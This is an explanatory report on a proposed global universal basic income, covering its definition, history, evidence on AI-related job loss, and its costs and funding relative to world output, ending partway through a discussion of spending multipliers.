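# Global Universal Basic Income as a Response to Technological Unemployment and Economic Collapse: Costs, Funding and Design

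## What a global basic income is and what it is meant to solve

A global basic income is a proposed regular cash payment to every person in the world, regardless of income or employment, funded from many countries. No such scheme exists. Campaigners have proposed one since the 1970s, mainly to end extreme poverty. More recently, people who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to take over much paid work have turned to basic income to replace lost wages, and some see it as protection against economic collapse.

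The usual definition comes from the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), an international charity, whose *About basic income* lists five features. The payment is periodic (monthly, for example) rather than a one-off grant. It is paid in cash, so recipients decide what to buy. It goes to individuals rather than households. Everyone receives it, without a means test, and no one has to work or look for work to qualify. Many writers call this a universal basic income, or UBI.

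The definition does not fix an amount. Torry (2024), in *Basic Income*, points out that it also leaves open how often "periodic" is and who belongs to "all". National proposals differ on who is included. Van Parijs (2000), in a background paper also titled *Basic Income*, describes schemes for citizens only and schemes for all legal residents, and notes that most of those that include children pay them less than adults. A worldwide scheme would not have to choose between nationalities, but it would still have to decide how to treat children. Van Parijs also says that a basic income need not be enough to live on and need not replace other benefits, though people often assume both. Nobody can therefore judge whether a basic income is affordable without knowing the amount and which benefits, if any, it would replace.

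### Two near relatives, with an example

A guaranteed minimum income tops up people's incomes only if they fall below a set level. A negative income tax gives everyone the same tax credit, and the state pays the difference to anyone whose tax bill is smaller than the credit. The economist Milton Friedman saw the negative income tax as a way to replace the whole American welfare state, as the International Monetary Fund (IMF) reports in *What is universal basic income* (2018).

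In a hypothetical economy of three people, Ana earns nothing, Ben earns $200 a month and Carla earns $2,800, for a total of $3,000. The government wants everyone to have at least $300 a month.

Under a guaranteed minimum income, the government pays Ana $300, tops Ben up by $100 and taxes Carla $400 to cover the cost. Under a basic income, it pays each of the three $300, and a 30 per cent tax on all earnings raises the $900 needed, with Ben paying $60 and Carla $840. Under a negative income tax with the same rate and a $300 credit, Ben's $60 tax is subtracted from his credit, so he receives $240, while the credit reduces Carla's tax from $840 to $540.

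| Dollars a month | Ana | Ben | Carla | Government pays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings | 0 | 200 | 2,800 | |
| Guaranteed minimum income | 300 | 300 | 2,400 | 400 |
| Basic income | 300 | 440 | 2,260 | 900 |
| Negative income tax | 300 | 440 | 2,260 | 540 |

Each of the three people ends up with the same amount of money under the basic income as under the negative income tax, but the two schemes move different amounts through the public budget. The basic income's gross cost is $900, which is the payment multiplied by the number of recipients. Its net cost is the amount that moves from net payers to net receivers after each person's added tax is set against their payment. That amount is $540, and Carla pays all of it.

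Van Parijs shows that a basic income costs more than a guaranteed minimum because it lets low earners keep more of what they earn, not because it pays everybody. Suppose the government pays $300 to all three but takes back every dollar of the first $300 that anyone earns. Ben then returns his $200 and ends with $300, and Carla pays $700 in tax, gets $300 back and ends with $2,400, exactly as under the guaranteed minimum. The gross cost is still $900, but the net cost falls to $400. The extra $140 in the table therefore pays for letting Ben keep 70 cents of each dollar he earns, whereas under the guaranteed minimum he works and ends with no more than Ana.

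Van Parijs concedes that the rich would not be the only ones paying for this. Lower tax rates at the very bottom require higher rates across a broad range of modest earnings, where most of the workforce is, and that could weaken the incentive to work and train there. The example leaves out this effect because it assumes that nobody changes how much they work.

A basic income also arrives before anyone has assessed the recipient's income, whereas a negative income tax normally follows the assessment. Van Parijs argues that the automatic payment reaches more of the poor, carries less stigma and does not stop when someone takes a job. But he concedes that the case for a negative income tax may be overwhelming where payment technology is primitive or the tax office is corrupt, because it avoids sending money out and collecting it back. A worldwide scheme would have to rely on weak tax offices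 in many places, but those offices would have just as much trouble assessing incomes for a negative income tax.

The names for these programs are often confused. *Exploring Universal Basic Income*, a World Bank study by Gentilini, Grosh and colleagues, cites Italy, where the government's "citizens income" passed for a basic income but was a slightly enlarged guaranteed minimum income. In the United States, "guaranteed income" differs from both. It means an unconditional cash payment to a chosen group of residents, according to the Stanford Basic Income Lab's *What is Basic Income*.

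### What "global" adds

If every government paid a basic income out of its own taxes, everyone in the world would have one, but the amounts would depend on each country's income. For example, if two countries of equal population produce $50,000 and $1,000 per person each year, and each pays out a tenth of its output, people in the first get $5,000 and people in the second get $100. If the countries pool the money instead, everyone gets $2,550. The amount a pooled global scheme can pay depends on world output per person, which is the value of everything produced in the world in a year divided by world population.

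This is the main argument of Equal Right, a British campaign group. Its *Global Basic Income* proposes a monthly payment to every adult and child, funded by taxes and charges on wealthy people and companies, as a floor beneath any national schemes. The group holds that national schemes alone could not secure basic rights for at least half of the world's people. Rich people would also receive the payment but, like Carla, would pay in far more than they received.

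Another argument for making a basic income global is that countries compete with one another. Van Parijs and Vanderborght, in *Basic Income in a Globalized Economy*, observe that capital and highly paid workers can move to wherever taxes are lower, and that the mere fear of this pushes governments to redistribute less. Generous benefits may also attract migrants who are likely to be net receivers. If a tax applied everywhere, nobody could avoid it by moving. Van Parijs and Vanderborght think that, with so little cultural agreement at world level, only a very simple benefit with very simple funding could ever come about, and they doubt that the institutions to run one will exist in the foreseeable future. Proposals for such institutions usually involve the United Nations (UN). Grimalda, Filgueira and colleagues, in *Building global citizenship through global basic income and progressive global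 taxation*, would have a UN agency run the scheme.

Adding up incomes across countries requires converting them to a common unit, either at market exchange rates, the prices at which currencies trade, or at purchasing power parity (PPP), which is based on what each currency buys. Suppose a dollar trades for 20 pesos, and a basket of food that costs $10 in the United States costs 80 pesos in the country that uses the peso. Then 8 pesos buy as much there as a dollar buys in the United States. An income of 40,000 pesos a year is $2,000 at market rates and $5,000 at PPP.

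The choice affects the size of a global payment. Thirty dollars sent to that country becomes 600 pesos, which buys as much food there as $75 buys in the United States. A fund would have to send only $12 to give people there what $30 buys in the United States. The choice also affects measured inequality. The economist Branko Milanovic estimated that the world Gini coefficient (0 for complete equality, 1 if one person has everything) was 0.66 at PPP in 1993 and 0.805 without the adjustment.

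### From a UN income to Equal Right

Basic income began as a local and national idea. BIEN's *A short history of the Basic Income idea* credits Thomas Spence with the first local proposal at the end of the eighteenth century and Joseph Charlier with the first national one in the middle of the nineteenth.

The global version came from the Dutch artist Pieter Kooistra (1922–1998), who developed his UNO plan in the 1970s. Scheepsma, a Dutch local politician who appeared in a 2020 television documentary about Kooistra, traces the plan to pictures Kooistra had seen of starving children in India. Kooistra set up a foundation to promote a small unconditional income for every human being. Van Parijs and Vanderborght write that he proposed to fund it with a special currency that nobody could hoard.

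Myron Frankman, an economist at McGill University in Canada, proposed funding the payment with income tax instead of the special currency. In *Ample Room at the Top*, Frankman (2004) called for a "planet-wide citizen's income" of $1,000 a year for each of the 6 billion people then alive. The total was $6 trillion, a fifth of the $30 trillion he used for world income. Additional income taxes averaging 39 per cent on the richest tenth of the world's people would have raised it, or 35 per cent after subtracting the $1,000 that each of them would also have received. His reasons were poverty, peace and the environment. *Justice, Sustainability and Progressive Taxation and Redistribution* (Frankman, 2008) again contrasted widespread poverty with the concentration of wealth among a few.

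René Heeskens founded the Global Basic Income Foundation in the Netherlands in 2000, after working for the UN Income Foundation, which was apparently Kooistra's. World Basic Income, in *Proposals for worldwide and regional basic incomes*, names the UN Income Foundation as the first organisation it knows of to propose regular cash for all people worldwide. Heeskens's foundation suggested starting at $10 a month and reaching $1 a day by 2015. It will not compromise on its convictions that poverty can and should end and that humanity as a whole owes every person the means to live. World Basic Income started in 2016 and later became Equal Right because its work had spread to other ways of moving wealth across borders, such as spending on health care and education.

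The idea thus began as an answer to poverty and inequality, though its supporters also mentioned automation. The Global Basic Income Foundation's *What is a Global Basic Income* gives nine general arguments for a basic income, and the sixth is that mechanisation, automation and computers make full employment ever harder to reach. The foundation took that argument from the debate over national basic incomes. Its reasons for making the payment *global* were compassion across borders, regulation of the world market and a stronger sense of common humanity.

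The argument from AI came later. BIEN now reports that leaders of several AI companies see a need for a basic income, in part to keep up demand. Alone, this is an argument for national schemes, since a government can support its own displaced workers. It supports a global scheme if the profits from AI arise in a few countries and the job losses elsewhere, because taxing a company in California helps a former call-centre worker in Manila only if some of the revenue is sent abroad.

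The two purposes also require very different sums. Ten dollars a month adds at least a third to the income of someone living on less than a dollar a day, but it replaces only about 0.3 per cent of the income of an office worker who has lost a salary of $3,000 a month.

### Why lost wages would matter so much

Technological unemployment is a lasting loss of paid work that occurs when machines do the work more cheaply and new jobs do not make up for the old ones. Machines have always destroyed some jobs, but world unemployment has so far not shown a lasting rise. Lennon (2026) reports that the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, projects a steady rate of 4.9 per cent for 2026, or about 186 million people, although losses in particular occupations may not show up in a world average.

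The concern makes sense because a family that loses its wages and owns no income-earning property has little left except public benefits and help from relatives. The ILO put the labour share, the part of total income that goes to workers, at 52.3 per cent worldwide in 2024, according to Gulf News' *Workers see dramatic fall in share of global income*. Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026) explains that the ILO's measure includes employees' pay and benefits, employers' social contributions, and the part of self-employed people's income that pays for their work. The rest, the capital share, goes to the owners of land, machines, buildings and patents, who tend to be wealthier.

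The labour share of income has been falling for two decades. UN News' *Tech progress, automation, AI, cut workers' share of wealth* (2024) reports that output per hour rose by 58 per cent from 2004 to 2024, while labour income rose by 53 per cent. These figures imply that the labour share fell from about 54 per cent to 52.3 per cent. The ILO warns that generative AI could reduce the share further. Technology is not the only possible cause, though, because nearly 40 per cent of the fall came in the pandemic years 2020 to 2022, according to Human Resources Online's *Global labour income share continues to decline*.

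Suppose an economy produces 100 and pays 52 of it in wages. Machines then take over a quarter of the paid work. For simplicity, assume that output stays the same and the machines cost nothing to run. Wages fall by 13 to 39, and capital income rises by the same amount, from 48 to 61. How much of that 13 could fund a basic income depends on public capture, the fraction of AI-generated capital income that governments obtain through tax or ownership. At a public capture of 30 per cent, governments would have 3.9 to distribute. Universal basic capital is an alternative or a supplement to a basic income, in which everyone gets a claim on capital, such as shares in a fund, and lives partly on the return.

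### Three meanings of "economic collapse"

People who recommend a basic income against economic collapse may have any of three events in mind.

- **A collapse of demand.** Firms can still produce 100, but the workers who lost 13 in wages stop buying and the owners who gained it save most of it, so goods go unsold. A payment to people who will spend it addresses this directly.
- **A collapse of tax revenue.** Output and sales may hold up while the tax base shrinks. If a government taxes wages at 30 per cent and capital income at 10 per cent, the same shift cuts its revenue from 20.4 to 17.8, just when more people need support.
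- **A collapse of output.** War, disaster or disease cuts production itself, say from 100 to 70. Cash can then change who gets the 70 but cannot supply the missing 30, and newly created money would mostly raise prices.

Grimalda and colleagues recommend a global basic income as an automatic safety net against shocks such as COVID-19. But the pandemic both closed workplaces and cut people's incomes, and a cash payment could make up only for the lost income.

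## What labour-market data show about job loss from AI

The case for using a basic income to replace lost wages depends on how many people lose them. In the United States, which has detailed and frequent figures, AI has not yet noticeably raised overall unemployment, although young people in some occupations seem to find it harder to get work. American figures do not cover the countries that sell office work to foreign companies, and those countries are central to the argument for a global basic income.

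### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts American employers announce each month and records the reasons they give. Employers cited AI for 20,992 cuts in November 2026, or 28 per cent of the month's total, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). The count was 1,265 in October and 38,579 in May, the latter according to the exchange operator CME Group (2026). Employers cited AI for 87,714 cuts from January to May and 142,393 from January to November, compared with 54,836 in all of 2025.

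Announced cuts for all other reasons halved over the same period, as the totals given by Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, imply.

| Announced US job cuts, January to November | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer cited AI | 54,694 | 142,393 | +160% |
| All other reasons | 1,116,127 | 550,117 | −51% |
| Total | 1,170,821 | 692,510 | −41% |

The share of announced job cuts attributed to AI rose from 5 to 21 per cent, partly because the total number of announced cuts fell. Government accounted for more than half of that fall, as its announced cuts dropped by 92 per cent.

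An employer's claim that AI caused layoffs does not prove that it did. Blaming AI may look better to investors than admitting to weak sales. Fairlie and Wu (2026) report in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has called AI a convenient scapegoat for downsizing. Some announcements are also long-range plans. Procter & Gamble, which named AI among its reasons, intends to cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030. But the count of layoffs attributed to AI can also be too low, because it misses companies that use AI to do the same work and stop replacing people who leave.

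The year's AI-attributed job cuts are small relative to the whole workforce. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) puts October employment at 163.6 million, so the cuts equal about one job in 1,150. If all of them had taken effect and nobody affected had found other work, the unemployment rate would be less than a tenth of a percentage point higher.

Workers report far more job losses to AI than employers do. The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned a survey of 1,250 American workers in summer 2026, and about 3 per cent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). Three per cent of 163.6 million workers is 4.9 million people, more than twenty times the 214,218 cuts that employers have attributed to AI since 2023. However, the estimate rests on fewer than forty respondents, each representing about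 130,000 workers, and dismissed workers may not know why they lost their jobs. About 6 per cent of respondents had taken a job that did not exist before AI, and 9 per cent attributed a promotion to AI.

### Employment and unemployment

Brown (2026) reports in *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November* that American unemployment fell to 4 per cent in November 2026, the lowest rate since January 2025. New claims for unemployment benefit fell to 181,000, the lowest since 1969, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026). Sudden mass layoffs would raise both figures.

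According to the same jobs report, employers shed 6,000 jobs, when economists had expected them to add about 90,000. The unemployment rate fell because people left the labour force, which shrank by 178,000 in the month and by 1 million over the year (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). The rate generally counts people as unemployed only if they have looked for work in the previous four weeks, so it leaves out those who have given up looking. The labour force may have shrunk for reasons other than AI. Brown notes that fewer immigrants are arriving, which also means that the economy needs fewer new jobs to keep unemployment low.

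These surveys could easily miss a modest AI effect. By the Bureau of Labor Statistics' standard, a monthly change in employment must exceed about 122,000 in its survey of employers, or about 650,000 in its survey of households, to be statistically significant. Even if all of the year's AI-attributed job cuts had taken effect in a single month, the drop would not have been statistically significant in the household survey.

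### Exposed occupations and entry-level hiring

Researchers therefore compare occupations whose tasks AI can do, which they call exposed, with occupations where it can do little. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used monthly records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest American payroll software provider. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations fell by 16 per cent relative to the comparison group, while that of experienced workers held steady. The absolute fall can be smaller. If employment in the comparison group grew from 100 to 105, for example, a 16 per cent relative fall would take the exposed group from 100 to about 88, a drop of about 12 per cent.

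The losses occurred mainly where AI automates work instead of assisting the worker, and they remained when the researchers excluded technology companies. The researchers also controlled for shocks to individual firms, so a bad year at a company that employs many young programmers cannot explain the result, although a shock to the whole occupation could. An economist writing in The Argument (*Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI*) objects that the declines began immediately after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, before companies knew how to use generative AI commercially, and suspects that wider economic conditions caused them.

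Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, a commentary from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. Workers in these occupations were not losing jobs any faster, but they were taking longer to find new ones. Slower job finding can raise unemployment on its own. If a share *s* of workers lose their jobs each month and a share *f* of the unemployed find one, the unemployment rate settles at *s*/(*s* + *f*). With *s* at 1 per cent and *f* at 25 per cent, the rate is 3.8 per cent. If *f* falls to 20 per cent, the rate rises to 4.8 per cent with no additional layoffs, and therefore no change in Challenger's count.

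Fairlie and Wu looked for this effect among graduates aged 22 to 25 who had left education, the group that should feel it first. They used the government's household survey to compare June to August 2026, when a new class enters the job market, with the previous four summers. Unemployment among these graduates did not spike, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not searching raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either. They also found some evidence of a link between unemployment in 2026 and occupations that people can do remotely, which could reflect AI or employers moving the work abroad.

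The payroll result and the graduate result can both be true. A graduate who cannot find a programming job and works in a café instead is missing from employment in an exposed occupation but does not count as unemployed. The survey also samples so few recent graduates that it could miss a moderate rise in their unemployment.

Pay may be falling behind even where people keep their jobs. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people ask Anthropic's AI, Claude, to do as a measure of exposure to AI. Real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7 per cent lower in the most exposed occupations, with no detectable effect on employment. The estimated loss is $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the reverse, with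 effects mainly on employment and little on pay. Edlich and Slok's largest effects were among low-paid and service workers, whose wages had grown unusually fast just after the pandemic, so part of the slowdown may be unrelated to AI. If Edlich and Slok are right, unemployment benefits would miss most of the people affected, because they still have jobs, but a basic income would reach them.

Yale's Budget Lab, a policy research centre, found no clear link between AI use and employment in an analysis dated 14 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Overall, the evidence for a drop in hiring of young people in some occupations is stronger than the evidence for a general loss of work.

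### What AI can do and what it has replaced

AI's abilities have grown much faster than any measured effect on jobs. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. Evaluators judge whether each result is at least as good as the professional's. At the time, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

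A score of 41.3 per cent means that the agent got that share of projects right, not that the same share of freelancers have lost their work. A client does not know in advance which projects the agent will get right, so someone must check all of them and redo more than half. Freelance projects also come with a written brief and a finished product to deliver, whereas many employees have to work out what a customer needs, deal with colleagues and answer for mistakes. Companies take time to change contracts, software and routines.

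Lower prices may also bring in more orders. If agents take over every project they can do, a share *s* of the total, the number of projects left for people stays the same only if total orders grow to 1/(1 − *s*) times their old level. When *s* is 41.3 per cent, orders must rise by 70 per cent, which is conceivable for something that has become much cheaper. When *s* is 90 per cent, orders must rise to ten times their old level. Growing demand can therefore protect jobs while AI does part of the work, but is unlikely to do so as AI comes close to doing all of it.

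The data in both employment studies also end too early to rule out larger job losses from the newer systems. The payroll records behind the 16 per cent estimate end in September 2025, when the best agents could complete hardly any of these projects. Fairlie and Wu's data end in August 2026, before Anthropic released its 41.3 per cent result.

### Whether new work will replace the old

Farms employed about 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and employ less than 2 per cent today. Tractors and other machines replaced farmhands, while factories, shops and offices hired workers for jobs the machines could not do.

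The Argument gives more recent cases. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that industrial robots lowered employment between 1990 and 2007, but mass unemployment did not follow. About a decade ago, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton suggested that people should stop training as radiologists, but radiology jobs are now more popular than ever. People can still suffer badly during a transition. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross found that after telephone companies automated their switchboards, later generations entered other occupations, but the operators who lost their jobs were worse off. Average height and weight fell during the Industrial Revolution, which strongly suggests that living standards dropped.

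The essay concludes that governments should repair unemployment insurance, which supports people between jobs regardless of why they are out of work, rather than create a basic income for a shock of unknown size.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects this transition to differ from earlier ones because AI may substitute for human labour in general, including the new work that would otherwise absorb displaced people. A farmhand's daughter could take an office job because a tractor could not do it, but an AI system might be able to. If it could do an hour of that work for $1, employers would have little reason to pay a person more. In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Employment data do not yet show losses close to that scale. Fairlie and Wu note that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has acknowledged that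 he expected more displacement by now.

One reader of the essay in The Argument considered what would happen to unemployment insurance if AI replaced workers across the economy. American benefits last about half a year and require recipients to keep applying for jobs, which makes no sense if there are none. Without the time limit and job search requirement, payments would still depend permanently on a person's last job, and a student who had never worked would get nothing. Removing that condition as well produces a basic income. The argument is sound if paid work disappears for good. If displaced people find new jobs within a year or two, repairing unemployment insurance is cheaper and directs the money to those who need it. Past transitions support repairing it, but they cannot show what happens when AI can also do the replacement jobs. A later section covers economic models of that possibility.

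### Gains and losses in different countries

All the employment evidence above is American, so it does not cover jobs that AI may eliminate in other countries. India's technology and outsourcing industry employs more than 5 million people and the Philippine industry close to 2 million, by their trade associations' estimates. In Kenya, people label data, moderate content and write to order for foreign clients. Much of this work consists of the calls, documents and code that AI handles best. If a company in Chicago replaces a Manila call centre with AI, the jobs are lost in the Philippines, and neither Challenger nor the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts them.

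Income from AI is spread unevenly across countries. The IMF reported in October 2026 that 32 countries accounted for 95 per cent of world growth, down from 54 in April, according to Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026). The United States and China make up more than three-quarters of net demand for imports of chips and other AI equipment. Their suppliers also benefit. South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Thailand all beat the IMF's forecasts, as Axios' *AI is creating economic winners, says IMF* (2026) reported in July.

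AI accounts for only part of this concentration. The IMF also blames the war involving Iran, which has raised oil prices and hurt countries that import energy. Growth during a data-centre construction boom is a poor guide to who will profit later. The IMF's head, Kristalina Georgieva, estimates that AI will over time affect about 40 per cent of jobs worldwide, but that figure includes jobs that AI improves as well as those it downgrades or eliminates.

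Where the gains and losses from AI fall matters for funding. In a hypothetical case, an American insurer pays a call centre in Manila $10 million a year, then switches to a Californian company's AI service for $3 million. The Philippines loses $10 million of income, while the insurer gains $7 million in profit and the AI company receives $3 million. If both governments collect 20 per cent of such income, Philippine revenue falls by $2 million, just as former call-centre workers need help, and American revenue rises by up to $2 million.

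If the call centre had been in Ohio, the government that taxed the new profits could have spent the money on the displaced workers. The Philippine government could tax AI services sold to Filipinos, but that tax would not apply to this contract, because the buyer and seller are both in the United States.

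## What different payments would cost against world output

The gross cost of a global basic income and the world's total output are both per-person amounts multiplied by the world's population. Population therefore cancels out of the ratio:

*cost as a share of world output = yearly payment ÷ yearly output per head*

The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (April 2026) puts world output in 2026 at $126.3 trillion at market exchange rates and $222.8 trillion at PPP. With a world population of about 8.3 billion, that is about $15,200 per head at market rates and $26,800 at PPP. Paying everyone $100 a month, or $1,200 a year, would therefore cost about 7.9 per cent of world output at market rates.

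| Monthly payment | Yearly payment | Gross cost, $ trillion | Share of output at market rates | Same, with half payments for children | Share of output at PPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $360 | 3.0 | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| $91 (extreme poverty line, $3 a day) | $1,095 | 9.1 | 7.2% | 6.1% | 4.1% |
| $100 | $1,200 | 10.0 | 7.9% | 6.7% | 4.5% |
| $500 | $6,000 | 49.8 | 39% | 34% | 22% |
| $1,000 | $12,000 | 99.6 | 79% | 67% | 45% |

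The Global Basic Income Foundation wanted to start with $10 a month, which would cost 0.8 per cent of world output. A payment of $1,000 a month would leave only about a fifth of output for investment, public services and everything people buy with their other income.

Growth and inflation both change these shares. Frankman's $1,000 a year would have cost a fifth of world income by his 2004 figures. It would cost 6.6 per cent now, but $1,000 also buys less than it did then.

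### Prices, children and national amounts

The PPP column applies if the payment buys the same amount everywhere. A payment of $100 a month would then cost 4.5 per cent of world output valued at common prices. The fund would need fewer actual dollars than the gross cost in the table. If local prices averaged 40 per cent of the American level across all recipients, the fund would send an average of $40 a month per person, or $4.0 trillion a year, which is 3.2 per cent of output at market rates.

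If payments had equal purchasing power everywhere, the fund would send more dollars to a person in Switzerland than to one in Malawi, a drawback for a scheme meant to reduce inequality.

The World Bank's extreme poverty line is $3.00 a day in 2021 prices, measured at purchasing power parity (PPP), so the cost of a payment at that level should be compared with world output at PPP. That share is 4.1 per cent, but it needs adjusting for inflation. If prices are 20 per cent higher than in 2021, it is 4.9 per cent.

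Halving the payment for children multiplies the cost by 1 − *c*/2, where *c* is children's share of the population. The table assumes that three people in ten are children, so the multiplier is 0.85. It is 0.75 where half the population are children, as in parts of Africa, and 0.9 where a fifth are. The saving therefore comes disproportionately from the countries with the most poverty.

A scheme could also vary the amount by country, for example by paying each person an amount equal to their national poverty line. People in richer countries would then receive more, because poverty lines are higher there.

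### Gross cost and net cost

Widerquist (2017), in *The Cost of Basic Income*, calculated the gross and net costs of a basic income in the United States. His illustrative scheme paid $12,000 a year to each adult and $6,000 to each child, and took back 50 cents of each dollar of other income until it had recovered the whole payment. A single adult earning $20,000 would receive $12,000, pay back $10,000 and gain $2,000. At $24,000 the gain would be zero. The gross cost was $3.415 trillion, but the net cost was about a sixth of that, at $539 billion, or 2.95 per cent of American output.

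A worldwide scheme would have a different ratio. In this example, everyone receives $100 a month, funded by a flat tax on all income, and the world's population is divided into five equal groups. The incomes below are round numbers chosen to average $15,200 a year and to be very unequal, as world incomes are. The tax rate must equal the cost as a share of income, which is 1,200 ÷ 15,200, or 7.9 per cent.

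| Dollars a year per person | Income | Tax | Payment | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest fifth | 800 | 63 | 1,200 | +1,137 |
| Second fifth | 2,200 | 174 | 1,200 | +1,026 |
| Middle fifth | 5,000 | 395 | 1,200 | +805 |
| Fourth fifth | 13,000 | 1,026 | 1,200 | +174 |
| Richest fifth | 55,000 | 4,342 | 1,200 | −3,142 |

For every five people, one from each group, the fund pays out $6,000, of which $3,142 moves from the richest person to the other four. The net cost is therefore 52 per cent of the gross cost. For the whole world, that is $5.2 trillion a year, or 4.1 per cent of world output.

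If a flat tax funds the payment, a person's net gain is the payment multiplied by (1 − own income ÷ average income). Everyone with a below-average income gains, whatever the size of the payment, and the ratio of net to gross cost depends only on how unequal incomes are. *The Cost of Universal Basic Income is the Net Transfer Amount*, by the basic income advocate Santens, gives the example of five people with incomes of $10, $20, $30, $50 and $100 who each put 40 per cent into a pool and share the total equally. The pool is $84, but the net transfer from richer to poorer is only $26.40, or 31 per cent. World incomes are more unequal than these, so net transfers would make up a larger share of a global payment.

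Widerquist's ratio is lower partly because his scheme takes the payment back so quickly as earnings rise. If it took back 25 cents of each dollar earned instead of 50, an adult earning $20,000 would gain $7,000 rather than $2,000, and people earning up to $48,000 would be net receivers. The net cost would be much higher because, as Van Parijs explains, low earners would keep more of what they earn.

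His estimate also leaves out the tax needed to raise the $539 billion. The 50 per cent charge stops at the income where a person breaks even, so it only reduces what net receivers gain. People above that income have to pay the $539 billion through another tax. Low earners pay the 50 per cent charge on top of whatever taxes they already pay.

Tax rates have to cover the gross cost, however low the net cost is. In the five-group world, a payment of $1,000 a month has a net cost of 41 per cent of output but needs a flat tax of 79 per cent. A worker who already pays 30 cents in tax on each extra dollar would then owe $1.09 on it. If people responded by working less, the rate would have to rise further. If total income fell by just over a fifth, even a rate of 100 per cent would not fund the payment. The danger is much smaller at $100 a month, where a 5 per cent fall in income raises the necessary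 rate only from 7.9 to 8.3 per cent.

Treating all output as taxable income also overstates how much governments could tax. Part of output replaces worn-out machines and buildings, and tax authorities in poor countries don't know about many earnings. If governments could tax only 60 per cent of output, the $100 payment would need a tax rate of 13 per cent, and $1,000 a month would be impossible.

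### Published costings at national poverty lines

Sumaila, Wabnitz and colleagues (2024), in *Utilizing basic income to create a sustainable, poverty-free tomorrow*, estimated the cost of a basic income in 186 countries, set at each country's poverty line. Paying all 7.7 billion people would cost $41.6 trillion a year, or 33 per cent of world output. Paying only those below their national poverty line would cost $7.1 trillion, or 5.6 per cent. UBC's press release, *Basic income could solve global poverty and stop environmental destruction, study finds* (2024), describes the larger scheme as a payment to all adults, but the study's figure also includes children.

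Besides the payments, these totals include Sumaila and colleagues' estimate of the harm that taxes do by discouraging work, production and purchases. That harm is a legitimate cost to society, but a fund would not have to raise money to cover it. Their percentages imply a world output of about $126 trillion. This happens to match the IMF's 2026 figure at market rates, but the study used 2019 population data and appears to measure output at PPP. The IMF puts 2019 output at $88.5 trillion at market rates. Dividing $41.6 trillion by that would give 47 per cent, but would mix the two measures.

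Three-quarters of the money would go to people in rich countries, who make up a fifth of the world's population. The study groups countries by the UN's Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy. Payments to the 1.5 billion people in the highest group would cost $31.7 trillion, or about $21,100 each. Payments to the 472 million in the lowest group would cost $442 billion, or about $940 each. Sumaila and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern of payments could reinforce the world's economic hierarchies.

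The ILO's costing also used national poverty lines, but with half the adult amount for children. In *Universal Basic Income proposals in light of ILO standards*, Ortiz, Behrendt and colleagues (2018) estimated the cost for 130 countries. It came to 17.9 per cent of regional output in the Middle East and North Africa, about 25 per cent in Asia, Europe and Latin America, and 50.3 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa.

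The two studies' estimates are closer than they first appear. If three in ten people are children, paying them in full would raise the 25 per cent estimate to about 29 per cent, and Sumaila and colleagues' 33 per cent also includes the harm done by taxes. A payment at national poverty lines would therefore cost roughly a quarter to a third of world output before subtracting what people pay back in tax.

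Other costings are much lower because they assume smaller payments. Sumaila and colleagues cite a 2017 IMF estimate that a basic income would cost an average of 6.5 per cent of output in the advanced economies it examined and 3.75 per cent in the emerging ones. Spending 6.5 per cent of output would pay each person 6.5 per cent of output per head, which is $3,250 a year in a country that produces $50,000 per person.

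Governments could also offset some of the cost by ending benefits that the basic income replaces. Ortiz and colleagues accept that it might replace general social assistance and unemployment benefits. They oppose using it to replace public pensions and other social insurance, because many people would then receive less than they do now. If a $500 monthly basic income replaced a retired worker's $1,500 monthly pension, the government would save $1,000 a month at the worker's expense.

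### Whether the payment would raise world output by 130 per cent

Sumaila and colleagues also estimate that a basic income for everyone would add $163.4 trillion, or 129.8 per cent, to world output. If that were right, the added output would exceed the cost of the payments.

The estimate depends on a multiplier, the extra income that results from each extra dollar of spending. If people spend 80% of any extra income, someone who receives a dollar spends 80 cents, the shopkeeper who receives that spends 64 cents, and so on. Including the original dollar, these amounts add up to $5. In general, the multiplier is 1/(1 − *c*), where *c* is the share of extra income that people spend. Sumaila and colleagues capped *c* at 0.82 for whole populations, which gives a multiplier of up to 5.6. For people below the poverty line, they assumed that *c* was 10% higher, which gives a multiplier of up to about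 10. After allowing for the cost of raising taxes, they estimated that each dollar would add $3.90 to output if paid to everyone and $6.90 if paid to the poor.

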